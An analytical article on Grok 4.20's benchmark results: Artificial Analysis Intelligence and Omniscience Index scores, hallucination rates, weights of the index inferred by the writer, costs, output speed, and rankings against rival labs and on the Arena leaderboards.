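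The table gives approximate results per 100 questions, calculated from accuracy and hallucination rates. The last column shows right answers as a share of right and wrong answers combined.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 41 | 38 | 21 | 64% | 4 | 52% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 25 | 54 | 21 | 72% | −29 | 32% |
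| Grok 4.20 Beta | 35 at most | – | – | 22% | 20 at most | 71% at most |
| Grok 4.20, April revision | 27 | 12 | 61 | 17% | 15 | 69% |
| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 16 | 49 | 25% | 19 | 68% |
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 26 | 22 | 54% | 26 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% | 33 | 71% |

The hallucination rate tripled from the April revision to Grok 4.5, but roughly two-thirds of the answers from each model were right. Grok 4.5 answered twice as many questions, so it gave twice as many right answers and twice as many wrong ones.

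Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which led the Omniscience Index in March, had more than double Grok 4.20 Beta's hallucination rate, but at least as large a share of the answers it gave were right. Grok made fewer errors in total, which matters most to users for whom a wrong answer is much worse than none. The Omniscience Index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and by that measure Gemini was clearly better.

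Google Cloud, which began selling access to Grok 4.20 on April 14, promises "consistently truthful" responses on its product page, *Grok 4.20*. That claim goes well beyond the test results. These questions are meant for experts, but about three in ten of the April revision's answers to them were wrong.

A model can know a lot and still have a low hallucination rate. On November 1, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on the revised test, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got nearly 59% of the questions right. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but scored only 46, so it must have been wrong on about two-thirds of the rest. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so these scores are not directly comparable with Grok's from March.

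### What the test leaves out

Every model in this test is told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, an instruction chatbot users rarely give. Grok 4.20 Beta also scored highest on IFBench, which tests instruction following, so some of its low hallucination rate may come from following that instruction rather than from a general habit of caution. This is only a guess. Running the same questions without the instruction would be a simple way to test it, but Jackson and colleagues report no such run.

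AA-Omniscience also covers only facts recalled from memory. It gives the model no text to work from, so it can't detect errors such as misstating a clause when summarizing a contract. Jackson and colleagues distinguish their test from those that look for contradictions between a model's answer and the material it was given.

Searching the web introduces a different kind of error. Kuzevska asked Grok and three competitors, all with web access, how many Chinese military aircraft had flown near Taiwan on March 7, 2026. CNN had reported two aircraft on March 6 and none on March 7. All four models answered two, and Grok cited Reuters and the Japan Times. All four had given the correct date earlier in the same session.

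This was a single question, and she used Beta 2 in xAI's chatbot rather than the API model that Artificial Analysis tested. It is still a good example of an error that a model's tendency to decline questions does little to prevent. The models found a real event but assigned it to the wrong day, and there was no obvious sign that they lacked the answer.

One invented fact can spoil a long, otherwise sound document. Artificial Analysis now checks for such errors in a separate test built with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The model reads case files and writes documents such as legal memos, which graders compare with the files. A memo that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

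## How do the results add up to 48, and where were the missing 9 points?

Grok 4.20 Beta gained 6 points over Grok 4, more than 4 of them because it declined far more of the factual questions it couldn't answer and followed instructions more exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored higher mainly because it did better at coding, office work, factual knowledge and hard academic questions. Nearly all of the gap to GPT-5.4 came from two tests, office work and command-line tasks.

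Artificial Analysis has published only some of the weights used to calculate these figures. The rest are inferred here, but few other values would fit the published scores.

### The weights in version 4.0

Version 4.0 sorted the ten tests into four categories and gave each category 25% of the total. *LLM Benchmark Results*, a web page that combines the index with other rankings, lists the members of each:

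- Agents: GDPval-AA and τ²-Bench Telecom
- Coding: Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode
- General: AA-LCR, AA-Omniscience and IFBench
- Scientific reasoning: Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and CritPt

AA-Omniscience supplies two scores, accuracy and the non-hallucination rate. Each had a weight of 6.25%, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site that covered the launch of version 4.0. That leaves 12.5% for the other two general tests, presumably 6.25% each.

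The coding weights can be inferred from Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Index, which LLMBase lists as 42.2 for Grok 4.20 with reasoning. Counting Terminal-Bench Hard twice as much as SciCode gives (2 × 40.9 + 44.7) / 3 = 42.2, while an even split gives 42.8. LLMBase lists 25.4 for the non-reasoning variant, which also matches the 2-to-1 split; an even split would give 27.1. If the overall index used the same proportions, Terminal-Bench Hard had about 16.7% of its weight and SciCode 8.3%.

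The best guide to the science weights in March is the next version, 4.1. In its June announcement of that version, Artificial Analysis (2026) published every weight, including 12% for Humanity's Last Exam, 6% for GPQA Diamond and 6% for CritPt. Version 4.1 kept the 2-to-1 split in coding. If it kept the proportions among the science tests too, their weights in March were 12.5%, 6.25% and 6.25%.

The agents category is the least certain, because Artificial Analysis deliberately changed its weight in June. A 2-to-1 split in favor of GDPval-AA, or 16.7% and 8.3%, fits the March scores best. The full formula would then be

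Index = ¼ × [(2G + T)/3 + (2B + S)/3 + (A + N + L + F)/4 + (2H + Q + C)/4]

Each letter stands for a score on a scale of 0 to 100. G is GDPval-AA, T is the phone-support test, B is Terminal-Bench Hard and S is SciCode. A is accuracy on AA-Omniscience, and N is the non-hallucination rate on the same test. L is the long-document test, F is IFBench, H is Humanity's Last Exam, Q is GPQA Diamond and C is CritPt.

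A test's weight is a poor guide to how much a single task matters, because some tests have far more tasks than others. Solving one more of the 44 Terminal-Bench tasks on all three attempts would have added almost 0.4 points to the index. The same increase would take about 65 more correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,158 questions.

### From an Elo rating to a score

GDPval-AA produces an Elo rating, which has to become a number from 0 to 100 before it can enter the average. The likely formula is

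Score = 100 × (Elo − 500) / 2000

with results below 0 or above 100 cut off at those limits. Artificial Analysis gives this formula for AA-Briefcase, a newer test of office work that also uses Elo ratings. It has not published the one for version 4.0.

Two ratings on the March leaderboard support a floor of 500. In a copy of the Artificial Analysis page archived on March 18, two models are rated exactly 500 with no margin of error, although more than 90 others are rated lower. Those two ratings look assigned rather than measured, and 500 would be a natural choice if that rating was worth zero points.

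The same copy lists Grok 4.20 at 1061 Elo, one point below the figure reported at release. Its test score is therefore 100 × (1061 − 500) / 2000, or about 28. GPT-5.4, first on the leaderboard with 1667, scores 58. Every 100 Elo points add 5 points to the test score and about 0.8 to the index.

VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it evaluates the model, so that adding new models to the comparisons doesn't change the index. The public rating keeps changing. Raschka (2026), whose gallery of AI models tracks a later version of the index, warns that frozen ratings and rounding can make a total rebuilt from public scores differ slightly from the official one. The difference should be tiny for Grok 4.20, because its rating had moved by only one point.

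### Rebuilding the total

Multiplying each score by its weight gives the points that each test contributed. An asterisk marks an inferred weight.

| Test | Weight | Grok 4.20's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 16.7%* | 28.1 | 4.7 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 8.3%* | 96.5 | 8.0 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 16.7%* | 40.9 | 6.8 |
| SciCode | 8.3%* | 44.7 | 3.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 6.25% | 78 | 4.9 |
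| AA-LCR | 6.25%* | 59.0 | 3.7 |
| IFBench | 6.25%* | 82.9 | 5.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.5%* | 30.0 | 3.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6.25%* | 88.5 | 5.5 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy and CritPt | 6.25% and 6.25%* | about 35 together | 2.2 |
| Total | 100% | | 48.5 |

The last row is the published total minus the other nine terms, which add up to 46.3. Grok's accuracy and CritPt score must add up to about 35. Its accuracy was at most 35%, and the April revision's was about 27%, so a CritPt score between 0 and 8% would make up the rest. That is plausible, since even Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored only 18% on CritPt.

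Other ways of splitting the agents category fail this check. If its two tests had equal weights, the nine known terms would add up to 49.1, which is more than the total. If GDPval-AA had three times the weight of phone support, accuracy and CritPt would have to add up to 58, which would put Grok above Gemini on research physics. The check also supports the Elo formula. If the divisor were 1500 instead of 2000, accuracy and CritPt would add up to only about 10, and Grok surely got more than a tenth of the factual questions right.

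The same sum shows that the non-reasoning variant hallucinated much more often. Its total was 29.7, and the eight known tests account for about 27.6. That leaves 2.1 points for accuracy, non-hallucination and CritPt, so those three scores added up to only about 33. Even if the model had scored zero on accuracy and CritPt, its non-hallucination rate could not have been much above 33%. Its hallucination rate was therefore at least about two-thirds, compared with 22% with reasoning. The record for not hallucinating applies only to reasoning mode.

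### Where the gain over Grok 4 came from

The published totals are whole numbers, so Grok 4's 42 could be anything from 41.5 to 42.5. Grok 4.20's more precise score is 48.5, which means it gained between 6 and 7 points over Grok 4.

The largest part of Grok 4.20's gain over Grok 4 came from declining to answer more often. The non-hallucination rate rose from 36% to 78%, which added 2.6 points to the index. IFBench added 1.8 points. On GDPval-AA, Grok 4 was rated 989 in the March 18 copy, so Grok 4.20's improvement there added 0.6 points.

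Grok 4, however, got 41% of the factual questions right, at least 6 percentage points more than Grok 4.20. This lowered the newer model's total score by 0.4 points, or by 0.9 if its accuracy was as low as the April revision's.

These changes add up to between 4.2 and 4.7 points. The other seven tests, which cover coding, science, phone support and long documents, must account for the remaining 1.3 to 2.8. They make up almost two-thirds of the total weight, so Grok 4.20 beat its predecessor on them by an average of only 2 to 4 percentage points. Scores on individual tests may have changed much more, in either direction. Still, coding and science improved less over eight months of development than the headline gain suggests.

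### Where Gemini and GPT-5.4 were ahead

Rounding also affects the gap to the leaders. A score of 57 could be anything from 56.5 to 57.5, so the actual gap was between 8 and 9 points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's scores are known for most of the index, but GPT-5.4's are known for only a few tests, including the two that matter most. On Terminal-Bench Hard, GPT-5.4 scored 57.6% and Gemini 53.8%, according to MEO Advisors' *Terminal-Bench Hard* (2026), a leaderboard that repeats Artificial Analysis data. The table shows each rival's lead over Grok 4.20 in index points, with a minus sign where Grok was ahead.

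| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| SciCode | 1.2 | – |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy and CritPt | 2.4 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | −1.8 | – |
| All other tests combined | 1.6 to 2.6 | −0.1 to 0.9 |
| Total gap | 8 to 9 | 8 to 9 |

The GPQA figures are approximate because they use scores that Google and OpenAI reported themselves.

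Grok fell 3.3 points behind Gemini on coding and another 2.1 on office work. Grok's separate knowledge and physics scores are unknown, so only their sum can be compared. Gemini's 55% knowledge accuracy and 18% on CritPt, the physics benchmark, add up to 73, more than twice Grok's total of about 35.

The remaining tests in Gemini's column are Humanity's Last Exam, the long-document test, IFBench and phone support. Grok scored highest on IFBench and, as Aigazine reported, beat both rivals on phone support. Gemini must therefore have made up the 1.6 to 2.6 points, and a little more, on the exam and the long-document test. If it made them all up on the exam, it would have scored at least 43% there, against Grok's 30%.

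GPT-5.4 reached the same total in a different way. GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench Hard gave it a 7.8-point lead over Grok, so the two models were almost level on the other two-thirds of the index. There, GPT-5.4's advantages in some areas roughly cancelled out Grok's record for non-hallucination and its lead in following instructions.

### The value of saying "I don't know"

Grok's caution helped it more in the Intelligence Index than in the Omniscience Index, because version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index gave the non-hallucination rate the same weight as accuracy. A model that declined every question would score 0 for accuracy and 100 for non-hallucination, which would add 6.25 points to its Intelligence Index score.

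That is close to the best results from real models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview earned about 6.6 points from its 55% accuracy and 50% non-hallucination rate. Grok 4.20 earned between 6.6 and 7.1 points if its accuracy was between 27% and 35%. So the two models were about even on this part of the index, although Gemini was far ahead on the Omniscience Index.

The older Gemini 3 Pro Preview is a clearer example of the problem. VentureBeat reported in January that it had the highest accuracy of any model, 54%, but also a hallucination rate of 88%. It earned only 4.1 points, fewer than a model would earn by declining every question.

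From June onward, Artificial Analysis gave accuracy twice the weight of non-hallucination. If it had split the same 12.5% that way in March, Grok's total would have been about a point lower and Gemini's almost unchanged.

### Would other weights have changed the ranking?

Reasonable changes to the weights would have moved Grok's score but not brought it level with the leaders. With the June weights, Grok's March scores give it about 47.5. The part of Gemini's lead that can be measured test by test grows from 6.4 points to 7.8, because office work and factual knowledge count for more and non-hallucination for less. This calculation is only illustrative, because Artificial Analysis chose the June weights for a harder set of tests.

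The weighting of the tests affects Grok's score much more than its distance from Gemini. If all ten tests counted equally, Grok would score about 53 instead of 48, while the measurable part of Gemini's lead would shrink only slightly, to just under 6 points.

To tie with Gemini, Grok would need its best result, the non-hallucination rate, to make up about 28% of the index's total weight instead of 6.25%. Leaving that rate out would widen the gap to about 11 points.

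The tie for first place was more fragile. The Elo formula divides by 2000, which is a choice. Dividing by 1500 instead would have stretched the differences on GDPval-AA by a third, and GPT-5.4 would have gained about a point on Gemini and 1.7 points on Grok.

### The margin of error

Artificial Analysis estimates that Grok's score would vary by about 1 point either way if the same tests were run again. It based that margin on more than ten repeats of the tests on certain models, VentureBeat reported.

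A different set of equally hard questions could change the score more. Terminal-Bench Hard has a sixth of the index's weight but only 44 tasks. If these are treated as a random sample of similar tasks, the usual formula for sampling error gives Grok's 40.9% a margin of about 15 percentage points either way, or 2.4 points on the index. Including the other tests raises the index margin to roughly 2.5 points. This is a rough upper estimate because it assumes that all three attempts at a task end the same way.

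The uncertainty matters less when comparing two models, because both faced the same tasks and an unusually hard selection would lower both scores. A gap of 8 or 9 points is much larger than either margin of error, and it appears on several unrelated tests.

### Questions that models may have seen

Most of the index used public questions, which can end up in a model's training data. In its announcement of version 4.3, Artificial Analysis lists AA-Omniscience and CritPt as having private questions or answers, but not GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR or Humanity's Last Exam. Those two tests had less than 19% of the index's weight in March, and by September tests with private questions or answers made up 45%.

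Leaks can't easily explain Gemini's lead, because it was also large on the private tests, except in non-hallucination rate. Grok's gain is harder to judge. IFBench, which contributed 1.8 points, is public, so xAI could have trained on the test or on similar instructions, though there is no evidence that it did. The 2.6 points from declining to answer came from mostly secret questions, but secrecy protects that score less than it protects accuracy, because a developer can train a model to decline more often without seeing the questions.

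### Is one number enough?

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index has limitations and may not suit every use, but calls it "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric". A single number is practical because few buyers have time to study ten tests for hundreds of models, and an average makes it harder for a company to advertise only its best result. xAI could truthfully have presented Grok 4.20 as first in following instructions and second in phone support, but those two rankings alone would suggest a stronger overall performance than its score of 48 shows.

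VentureBeat suggested that businesses with a particular use in mind look at the four category scores instead of the total. On the inferred weights, Grok got about 51 for agents, 42 for coding, 62 for general ability and 38 for science. These are more informative than the total, but the agents score is an average of 96.5 on phone support and 28 on office work, and is not close to either. A company choosing a model for one of those jobs would have learned more from the test for that job.

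## How fast and how expensive was it?

Running the Intelligence Index on Grok 4.20 Beta cost $484, about 70% less than for Grok 4 and a little over half as much as for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At launch it generated 267 tokens per second, roughly twice as fast as Gemini and more than three times as fast as GPT-5.4, but later measurements were much lower.

### From price per token to the bill

The Decoder reported that xAI's list price for Grok 4.20 Beta was $2 per million tokens of input, which the model reads, and $6 per million tokens of output, which it writes. Grok 4 cost $3 and $15. Customers also pay for the model's reasoning, which counts as output.

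Cost to run applies those prices to a fixed amount of work. In March, Artificial Analysis added up the tokens a model used on the ten tests and calculated

Cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

It left out the repeat runs that make the scores more reliable, so the figure is the price of going through the tests once.

A model with a low list price can still be expensive to run if it uses many tokens. GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview cost a similar $2 and $12. But according to Aigazine, GPT-5.2 used 130 million tokens and cost $2,304 in total, while Gemini used 56 million and cost $892. Those counts must cover only output tokens, because 56 million tokens would cost at most $672 at Gemini's prices, less than the $892 reported.

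GLM-5 is an even better example. LLMBase's *Model Comparison* lists it at $1 and $3.20, about half of Grok 4.20's prices. But it cost $547 to run, more than Grok. If GLM-5 had used as many tokens as Grok, it would have cost about $250, so it must have used more than twice as many. This is why SemiAnalysis, which publishes research on the AI industry, treats cost per task as more important than cost per token.

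### Where the 70% saving came from

Grok 4 cost $1,574 to run on the same version of the index in January, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. gu-log attributes the saving to lower prices and fewer tokens, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

Grok 4.20's input tokens were a third cheaper than Grok 4's, and its output tokens were 60% cheaper. If it had used the same tokens as Grok 4, its bill would have been between $630 (if all the spending was on output) and $1,049 (if it was all on input). The actual bill was $484, so Grok 4.20 must have used at least 23% fewer tokens.

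The costs of running rival models help narrow this down. Subtracting output costs from the totals for Gemini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 leaves their input costs, which imply that they used between 2 and 4.5 input tokens for every output token. If both Grok models were in the same range, lower prices cut the bill roughly in half, and lower token use cut the remainder by 35% to 42%.

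Under the same assumption, Grok 4 would have written roughly 55 to 75 million tokens and Grok 4.20 roughly 32 to 48 million. Grok 4.20 can't have written more than 81 million output tokens, because that is all $484 buys at $6 per million. It scored 6 points higher overall than Grok 4 despite writing less.

### What rivals cost

Two articles from DeepLearning.AI, *Gemini Takes the Lead* and *GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price*, give most of the rivals' costs. Prices in the table are per million tokens.

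| Model | Intelligence Index | Input price | Output price | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 48 | $2 | $6 | $484 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | $1 | $3.20 | $547 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | $2 | $12 | $892 |
| Grok 4 | 42 | $3 | $15 | $1,574 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | $1.75 | $14 | $2,304 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | $5 | $25 | $2,486 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57 | $2.50 | $15 | $2,950 |

GPT-5.2's figures are from February. In January, The Decoder had listed its cost as $2,322.

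The article on GPT-5.4 attributes the $2,950 to GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version, but this must be a mistake. Pro's output cost $180 per million tokens, so $2,950 would have bought at most 16 million tokens. The same article reports that the model used twice as many tokens as Gemini, or about 112 million, which fits the ordinary GPT-5.4.

Grok 4.20 was the cheapest of these seven models, but not by much. GLM-5 cost $63 more and scored 2 points higher. Gemini cost 84% more than Grok and scored 9 points higher. GPT-5.4 matched Gemini's score but cost more than three times as much.

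### Why not divide dollars by points?

Dividing the cost by the score gives about $10 per point for Grok 4.20, $16 for Gemini and $52 for GPT-5.4. As a measure of value for money, this ratio favors weak models, because a point isn't a fixed amount of useful work.

Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)* shows how cost per point can mislead, using a later, harder version of the index. The older gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, scores 12 and costs $122 to run, while xAI's Grok 4.5 scores 39 and costs $1,404. That is $10 per point against $36, so gpt-oss-120b appears to be more than three times better value. But gpt-oss-120b scored 0% on both the command-line test and a test of automating business tasks, so a customer who needed that work done would get nothing for the money.

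The March score weighted each test, but the March cost counted every token at full price, whichever test it came from. A test on which models wrote a lot could therefore make up most of the cost but barely affect the score. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* says the company now also reports a cost per task that uses the same weights as the index.

A buyer would do better to compare the cost per finished task of the models that are good enough for the job.

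### How fast did it write?

Output speed is the number of tokens the API delivers per second. In March, Artificial Analysis timed it from when the first piece of the response arrived, so the figure left out any wait before that. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard* describes eight measurements a day over the previous 72 hours. From March 2, the standard test used prompts of about 10,000 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. The company counted every model's output with the same OpenAI tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so the speeds were easier to compare.

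Grok 4.20 ran at 267 tokens per second, unusually fast for a model with its score. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* quotes Artificial Analysis's launch figure for GPT-5.4 as 74 tokens per second. That spring, AI Info Trend's *Which Large Language Model Leads in Intelligence, Speed, and Cost?* copied more speeds from Artificial Analysis: 455 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, 279 for gpt-oss-120b, 125 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 67 for GLM-5 and 48 for Claude Opus 4.6. By then, Grok 4.20 Beta had slowed to 216.

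Grok 4 was far slower. LLMBase's comparison from the same period lists it at 55 tokens per second, and Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4* gives a recent figure of 73.

A company can speed up individual responses by having each chip handle fewer requests at once, which makes each request more expensive to serve. Artificial Analysis forbids companies from doing this only for its tests, and uses a mystery shopper policy to help enforce the rule.

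### How long would a user wait?

Someone waiting for an answer may care more about the time to first answer token, which runs from sending the request to receiving the first piece of the answer. For a reasoning model, this includes the time it spends reasoning. Artificial Analysis has measured this time directly since November 2026. Before that, it estimated the time from the average number of reasoning tokens and the output speed.

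A difficult question might require 9,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer. At 267 tokens per second, the reasoning takes 34 seconds and the complete response takes 37. At Grok 4's 73 tokens per second, the reasoning takes about two minutes and the answer takes another 14 seconds. These times exclude the short delay before a model starts and assume it reasons as fast as it writes.

A model with a lower output speed can still finish a task quickly if it reasons less. In June, Artificial Analysis began reporting the average time per index task, which it calculates from token use and output speed. Grok 4.3, xAI's next model, was the fastest of the leading models at 1.5 minutes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took only 1.6 minutes and scored higher.

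### On the frontier of speed and intelligence

gu-log reported that at launch Grok 4.20 was on the "Pareto frontier" of speed against intelligence, together with gpt-oss-120b, meaning that no tested model was both faster and higher-scoring than Grok 4.20. Gemini scored higher but was slower, and gpt-oss-120b was faster with a lower score.

A place on such a frontier means only that no other model was both faster and higher-scoring. Many different models can be on it, so being there doesn't make a model the best choice.

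Grok could also have run much slower and still beaten, on speed, all five models that scored higher in AI Info Trend's list. The fastest of the five was Gemini, at 125 tokens per second.

### Did it slow down after launch?

The model probably did slow down, but the readings don't show why. The same March build dropped from 267 to 216 tokens per second during the spring. Later in the year, before the method changed in November, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.20 0309 v2 (Reasoning)* listed the April revision at 118, less than half the launch speed. That measurement also used 10,000-token prompts, so the method can't explain most of the difference. xAI may have had more customers sharing the same chips, assigned fewer chips to an aging model, or changed something in the revision itself.

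Artificial Analysis most recently measured the April revision at 132 and then 144 tokens per second. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 267, because Artificial Analysis now includes the wait for the first token when it calculates speed. It also averages several kinds of work, including agentic tasks, and uses the developer's own token counts.

The latest readings also don't show that the model has sped up since it was at 118. Speeds vary from one reading to the next even under the new method. The reasoning variant rose from 132 to 144, while the non-reasoning variant fell from 133 to 127.

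### A context window of 2 million tokens

Grok 4.20 had a context window of 2 million tokens, or about 3,000 printed pages by Artificial Analysis's estimate, up from 256,000 tokens for Grok 4. It scored 59% on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents. GPT-5.4 scored 74%, according to LLMBase, with a window about half as large. The documents for each question fill only a twentieth of Grok's window, so the test doesn't measure how well Grok would handle a million tokens or more.

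Filling the context window was also expensive. At $2 per million input tokens, reading one AA-LCR document set cost 20 cents and reading a full window cost $4. The model had to read everything again for each new question unless xAI had stored it. xAI now has separate rates for requests above 200,000 tokens. For the later Grok 4.5, Artificial Analysis reports that the cost doubles above that point.

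Google Cloud lists a context window of 2 million tokens for Grok 4.20, but xAI's own model page lists 1 million, so the size is now less certain. Among newer Grok models, Grok 4.3 has a window of 1 million tokens and Grok 4.5 has a window of 500,000.

### Stored text and later prices

Artificial Analysis calculated the March costs with all input at the full rate, although many customers pay less. In an agentic task, a program usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. AI companies can store text they have already processed and charge less when it is sent again. xAI now charges $0.20 per million tokens for this cached input to Grok 4.20, compared with $1.25 for new input. Artificial Analysis began including such discounts in its cost figures in June 2026.

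Including cache discounts in March would have lowered every bill but hardly affected the comparison with GPT-5.4. Even if all of GPT-5.4's input had been free, its output would have cost about $1,680, more than three times Grok's total bill. The gap between Grok and GLM-5 was only $63, so a difference in caching could have reversed their order.

xAI has since cut Grok 4.20's prices to $1.25 for input and $2.50 for output. It must have done so after April 30, when Artificial Analysis reported that the new Grok 4.3, at those same prices, was cheaper than Grok 4.20. With the new prices and no caching, the March run would have cost between $202 and $303.

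Grok 4.3's input tokens were 37.5% cheaper than Grok 4.20's and its output tokens 58.3% cheaper, but it cost $395 to run, only about 20% less than the April revision. Artificial Analysis noted that it generated 44% more output tokens, but at the new price those would still have cost 40% less than before. Grok 4.3 must also have used many more input tokens, perhaps because it took more steps in the agentic tests.

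In July, Grok 4.5 returned to prices of $2 and $6 and cost $0.31 per index task. Grok 4.6 followed in August at the same prices, but Artificial Analysis (2026) put its cost at $0.84 per task. Changes to the tests can also raise the cost per task. On the later version of the index, Grok 4.5 writes 27,000 tokens per task, up from about 14,000, and its cost has risen to $1.04.

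## Where did xAI stand among AI labs in March 2026?

In mid-March 2026, xAI ranked fifth on the Intelligence Index when counting only each lab's best model, behind Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Z AI. It had ranked first eight months earlier. People voting on anonymous answers placed Grok 4.20 much closer to the leaders for ordinary conversation, but far down the list for coding.

### The ranking by lab

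Artificial Analysis was already using version 4.0 of the index in January, so the January and March scores are directly comparable. Most of the rivals' March scores come from *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

| Lab | Best model in January 2026 | Best model in mid-March 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 48 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 57 | 9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, 51 | GPT-5.4, 57 | 6 |
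| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 49 | Claude Opus 4.6, 53 | 4 |
| Z AI | GLM-4.7, 42 | GLM-5, 50 | 8 |
| xAI | Grok 4, 42 | Grok 4.20 Beta, 48 | 6 |

GLM-5 in fourth place and Grok 4.20 in fifth were nearly tied. Grok 4.20 scored 48.5 to one decimal place, which puts GLM-5 between 1 and 2 points ahead, and each score has a margin of error of about one point.

xAI may also have been lower than fifth. GLM-5 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it, and it had the highest index score of any such model in February, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was already out by then, so it can't have scored more than 50. A score of 49 would still have put Moonshot ahead of xAI. MiniMax and Xiaomi also brought out new models that month, so the order may not have lasted long.

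xAI was fourth among American labs, ahead of Meta, whose most recent major release was Llama 4, from April 2025. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the stronger Llama 4 model scores 133 and Grok 4 scores 147. Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. It scores 155, six points higher than Grok 4.3 Beta, which xAI released nine days later.

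### How xAI lost the lead

In July 2025, Grok 4 became the first xAI model to lead the Intelligence Index. It led for about four weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook Grok 4 on November 18, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did so six days later.

xAI also released a new model in November, but Grok 4.1 Fast was a cheaper model and didn't win back any ground. On version 4.0 it scored 39, 3 points below Grok 4. Until March, then, xAI's best score still came from its flagship of the previous summer, and by January Z AI's GLM-4.7 had caught up with it.

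No xAI model took the lead between January and March 2026. GPT-5.2 was first in January, Claude Opus 4.6 passed it in early February, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed both two weeks later. GPT-5.4 tied Gemini in March.

Grok 4 was 9 points behind the leader in January, and Grok 4.20 was 9 points behind in March, so the new model kept xAI from falling further back but didn't narrow the gap. In January, Grok 4.20's score of 48 would have tied Google's best model for third place among labs. Google released that model in November, so by this measure xAI was about four months behind.

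### Fourth place in text, for a different version

Arena is a website where users type a prompt, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings much like Elo ratings. Aigazine reported that Grok 4.20 was fourth on Arena's text leaderboard and first on its search leaderboard. Both results are for Grok 4.20 Beta 1, an earlier build than the one Artificial Analysis tested. Arena listed Beta 1 two weeks before the later build existed.

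According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Beta 1 joined the text and search leaderboards on February 25, and the reasoning variant of the March build joined the text and coding leaderboards on March 16. Arena's monthly summary, *March 2026* (2026), ranks that variant seventh in text. It also lists a second set of rankings under the same name. These must belong to the multi-agent variant, because it was the only version of the March build that Arena added to its search leaderboard that month.

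| Arena leaderboard | Beta 1 (February) | March build, reasoning | March build, multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4th | 7th | 11th |
| Search | 2nd | – | 7th |
| Vision (questions about images) | – | 11th | 22nd |
| Code | – | 28th | – |

xAI's rankings on the text leaderboard were fairly stable. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026), the bank's copy of the leaderboard, shows Beta 1 still fourth and the reasoning variant still seventh on April 8, while the multi-agent variant had risen to ninth.

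The ratings behind these rankings were close. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy from March, lists Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning in first place at 1502 and Grok's reasoning variant in eighth at 1481. On an Elo scale, a 21-point gap means that voters should prefer Claude's answer 53% of the time. GPT-5.4, on a high reasoning setting, was 4 points ahead of Grok, which is less than the 9-point margin of error on each rating.

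xAI ranked third among labs in text if Beta 1 is included, and fourth if only the March build is. Z AI was well behind, with GLM-5 in 21st place at 1455. GLM-5 ranked higher than Grok on the coding leaderboard, where it was sixth overall when it came out in February and Grok was 28th in March.

### First place in search, for about a day

The search leaderboard compares models that can search the web. Beta 1 entered at the top with a rating of 1226, 7 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Search. Arena added Claude Opus 4.6 Search on February 26, a day after Grok. In Arena (2026), the search table from that week, an Anthropic model leads with 1255 and an xAI model is second with 1225. The table doesn't name the models, but Aigazine identifies them as Claude Opus 4.6 Search and Grok 4.20 Beta 1. Given Arena's margins of error, Grok could have ranked anywhere from second to fifth.

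Grok was still first when Arena's ratings were adjusted for style, such as the length and formatting of an answer. This optional adjustment is meant to separate an answer's content from its presentation. Aigazine reported that Grok had 1231 and Claude 1219 with the adjustment. Grok had 4,687 votes in both versions, so the adjustment alone changed the order.

Arena's official search ranking is the unadjusted one, because Arena stopped adjusting search ratings for style by default in August 2025, after noticing that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. "Second in search" is therefore the fairer summary, though readers who don't care about presentation have some reason to prefer the adjusted ranking.

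### Epoch AI and Vals AI

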